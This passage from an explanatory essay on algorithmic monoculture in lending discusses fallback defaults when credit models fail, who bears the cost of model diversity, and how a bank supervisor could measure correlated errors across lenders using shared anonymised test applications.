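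Whether a default is safe depends on whom it protects. When two signalling programs disagree, turning the signals red protects the trains. Refusing every application protects a lender from bad loans but harms sound borrowers. If all ten lenders do this, the backup causes the joint failure it was meant to prevent. Giving existing borrowers more time or offering small emergency loans would spread the risk more fairly.

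The lender also needs a way to tell when to switch to its backup. A model's confidence may stay high when its predictions are wrong, so the signal should come from elsewhere, such as a sudden rise in applications from closed industries or growing disagreement with the bank-transaction model. Staff should practise the switch in calm times.

Sometimes a shock removes the useful information from every source. If nobody knows whether restaurants will reopen in two months or two years, a lender can't tell from a restaurant owner's bank account or credit file whether she can repay a loan. An experienced loan officer can't tell either, and adding more models would only produce more guesses. Lenders can then limit the damage by making smaller loans, or a government can take on some of the risk.

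### Who pays for diversity

Even in calm years, diversity requires the lender to maintain a second system and decide what to do when the two disagree. Suppose each system wrongly refuses 3 percent of sound applicants, with no overlap between the two groups. If either system can block a loan, the lender refuses 6 percent of sound applicants. If approval from either is enough, it refuses none of them, but it also makes every bad loan that either system fails to spot.

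A lender that replaces its model with an unusual, slightly less accurate one bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit in a shock goes to borrowers whom its rivals have refused. It could profit from lending to them, but only if it had enough cash and could distinguish the sound borrowers from those its rivals were right to refuse. The chance of such a profit once in twenty years may not persuade a manager who has to explain this year's extra losses. Firms also have the incentives that Kleinberg and Raghavan described for sharing a model.

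A supervisor could change these incentives by accepting slightly lower capital reserves from lenders with a tested backup, or by paying a few lenders to maintain methods that nobody else uses. Either policy requires a way to check that the methods fail on different cases.

### Measuring diversity across firms

No lender can measure alone how far its model's errors match its rivals', because it doesn't see their mistakes. A bank supervisor could send all ten lenders the same anonymised applications, including some from past recessions and from 2020. The lenders would return only their decisions, which would keep their models secret. The supervisor could then count the sound borrowers whom every lender refused and calculate the correlation between the models' errors. It should also test a few models of its own that use different data and methods, to reveal any gap that all ten lenders share.

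The supervisor could also alter the applications to imitate a shock. For example, it could mark every unpaid loan as current, then check how many lenders changed their decisions and whether their backups detected the error. Nobody knows who would repay in an invented crisis, so the test can show whether the lenders act alike but not whether they are right. Health regulators could run similar tests with patient records, and insurers could require them as a condition of cover.

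A supervisor should keep some cases secret and replace them often, so that developers don't all correct the same mistakes. It should also avoid requiring every lender to use the same backup, which would create a new shared weakness.

Some sharing is still worthwhile. Salako and Strigini showed that contact between teams can improve each system enough to reduce joint failures, even though the remaining failures are more correlated. Boeing decided against using different application software on its 777 airliner because strict separation would have hindered communication. If a relief law changes what credit files mean, the supervisor should tell all ten lenders at once, even though they will then adjust their models in the same way.
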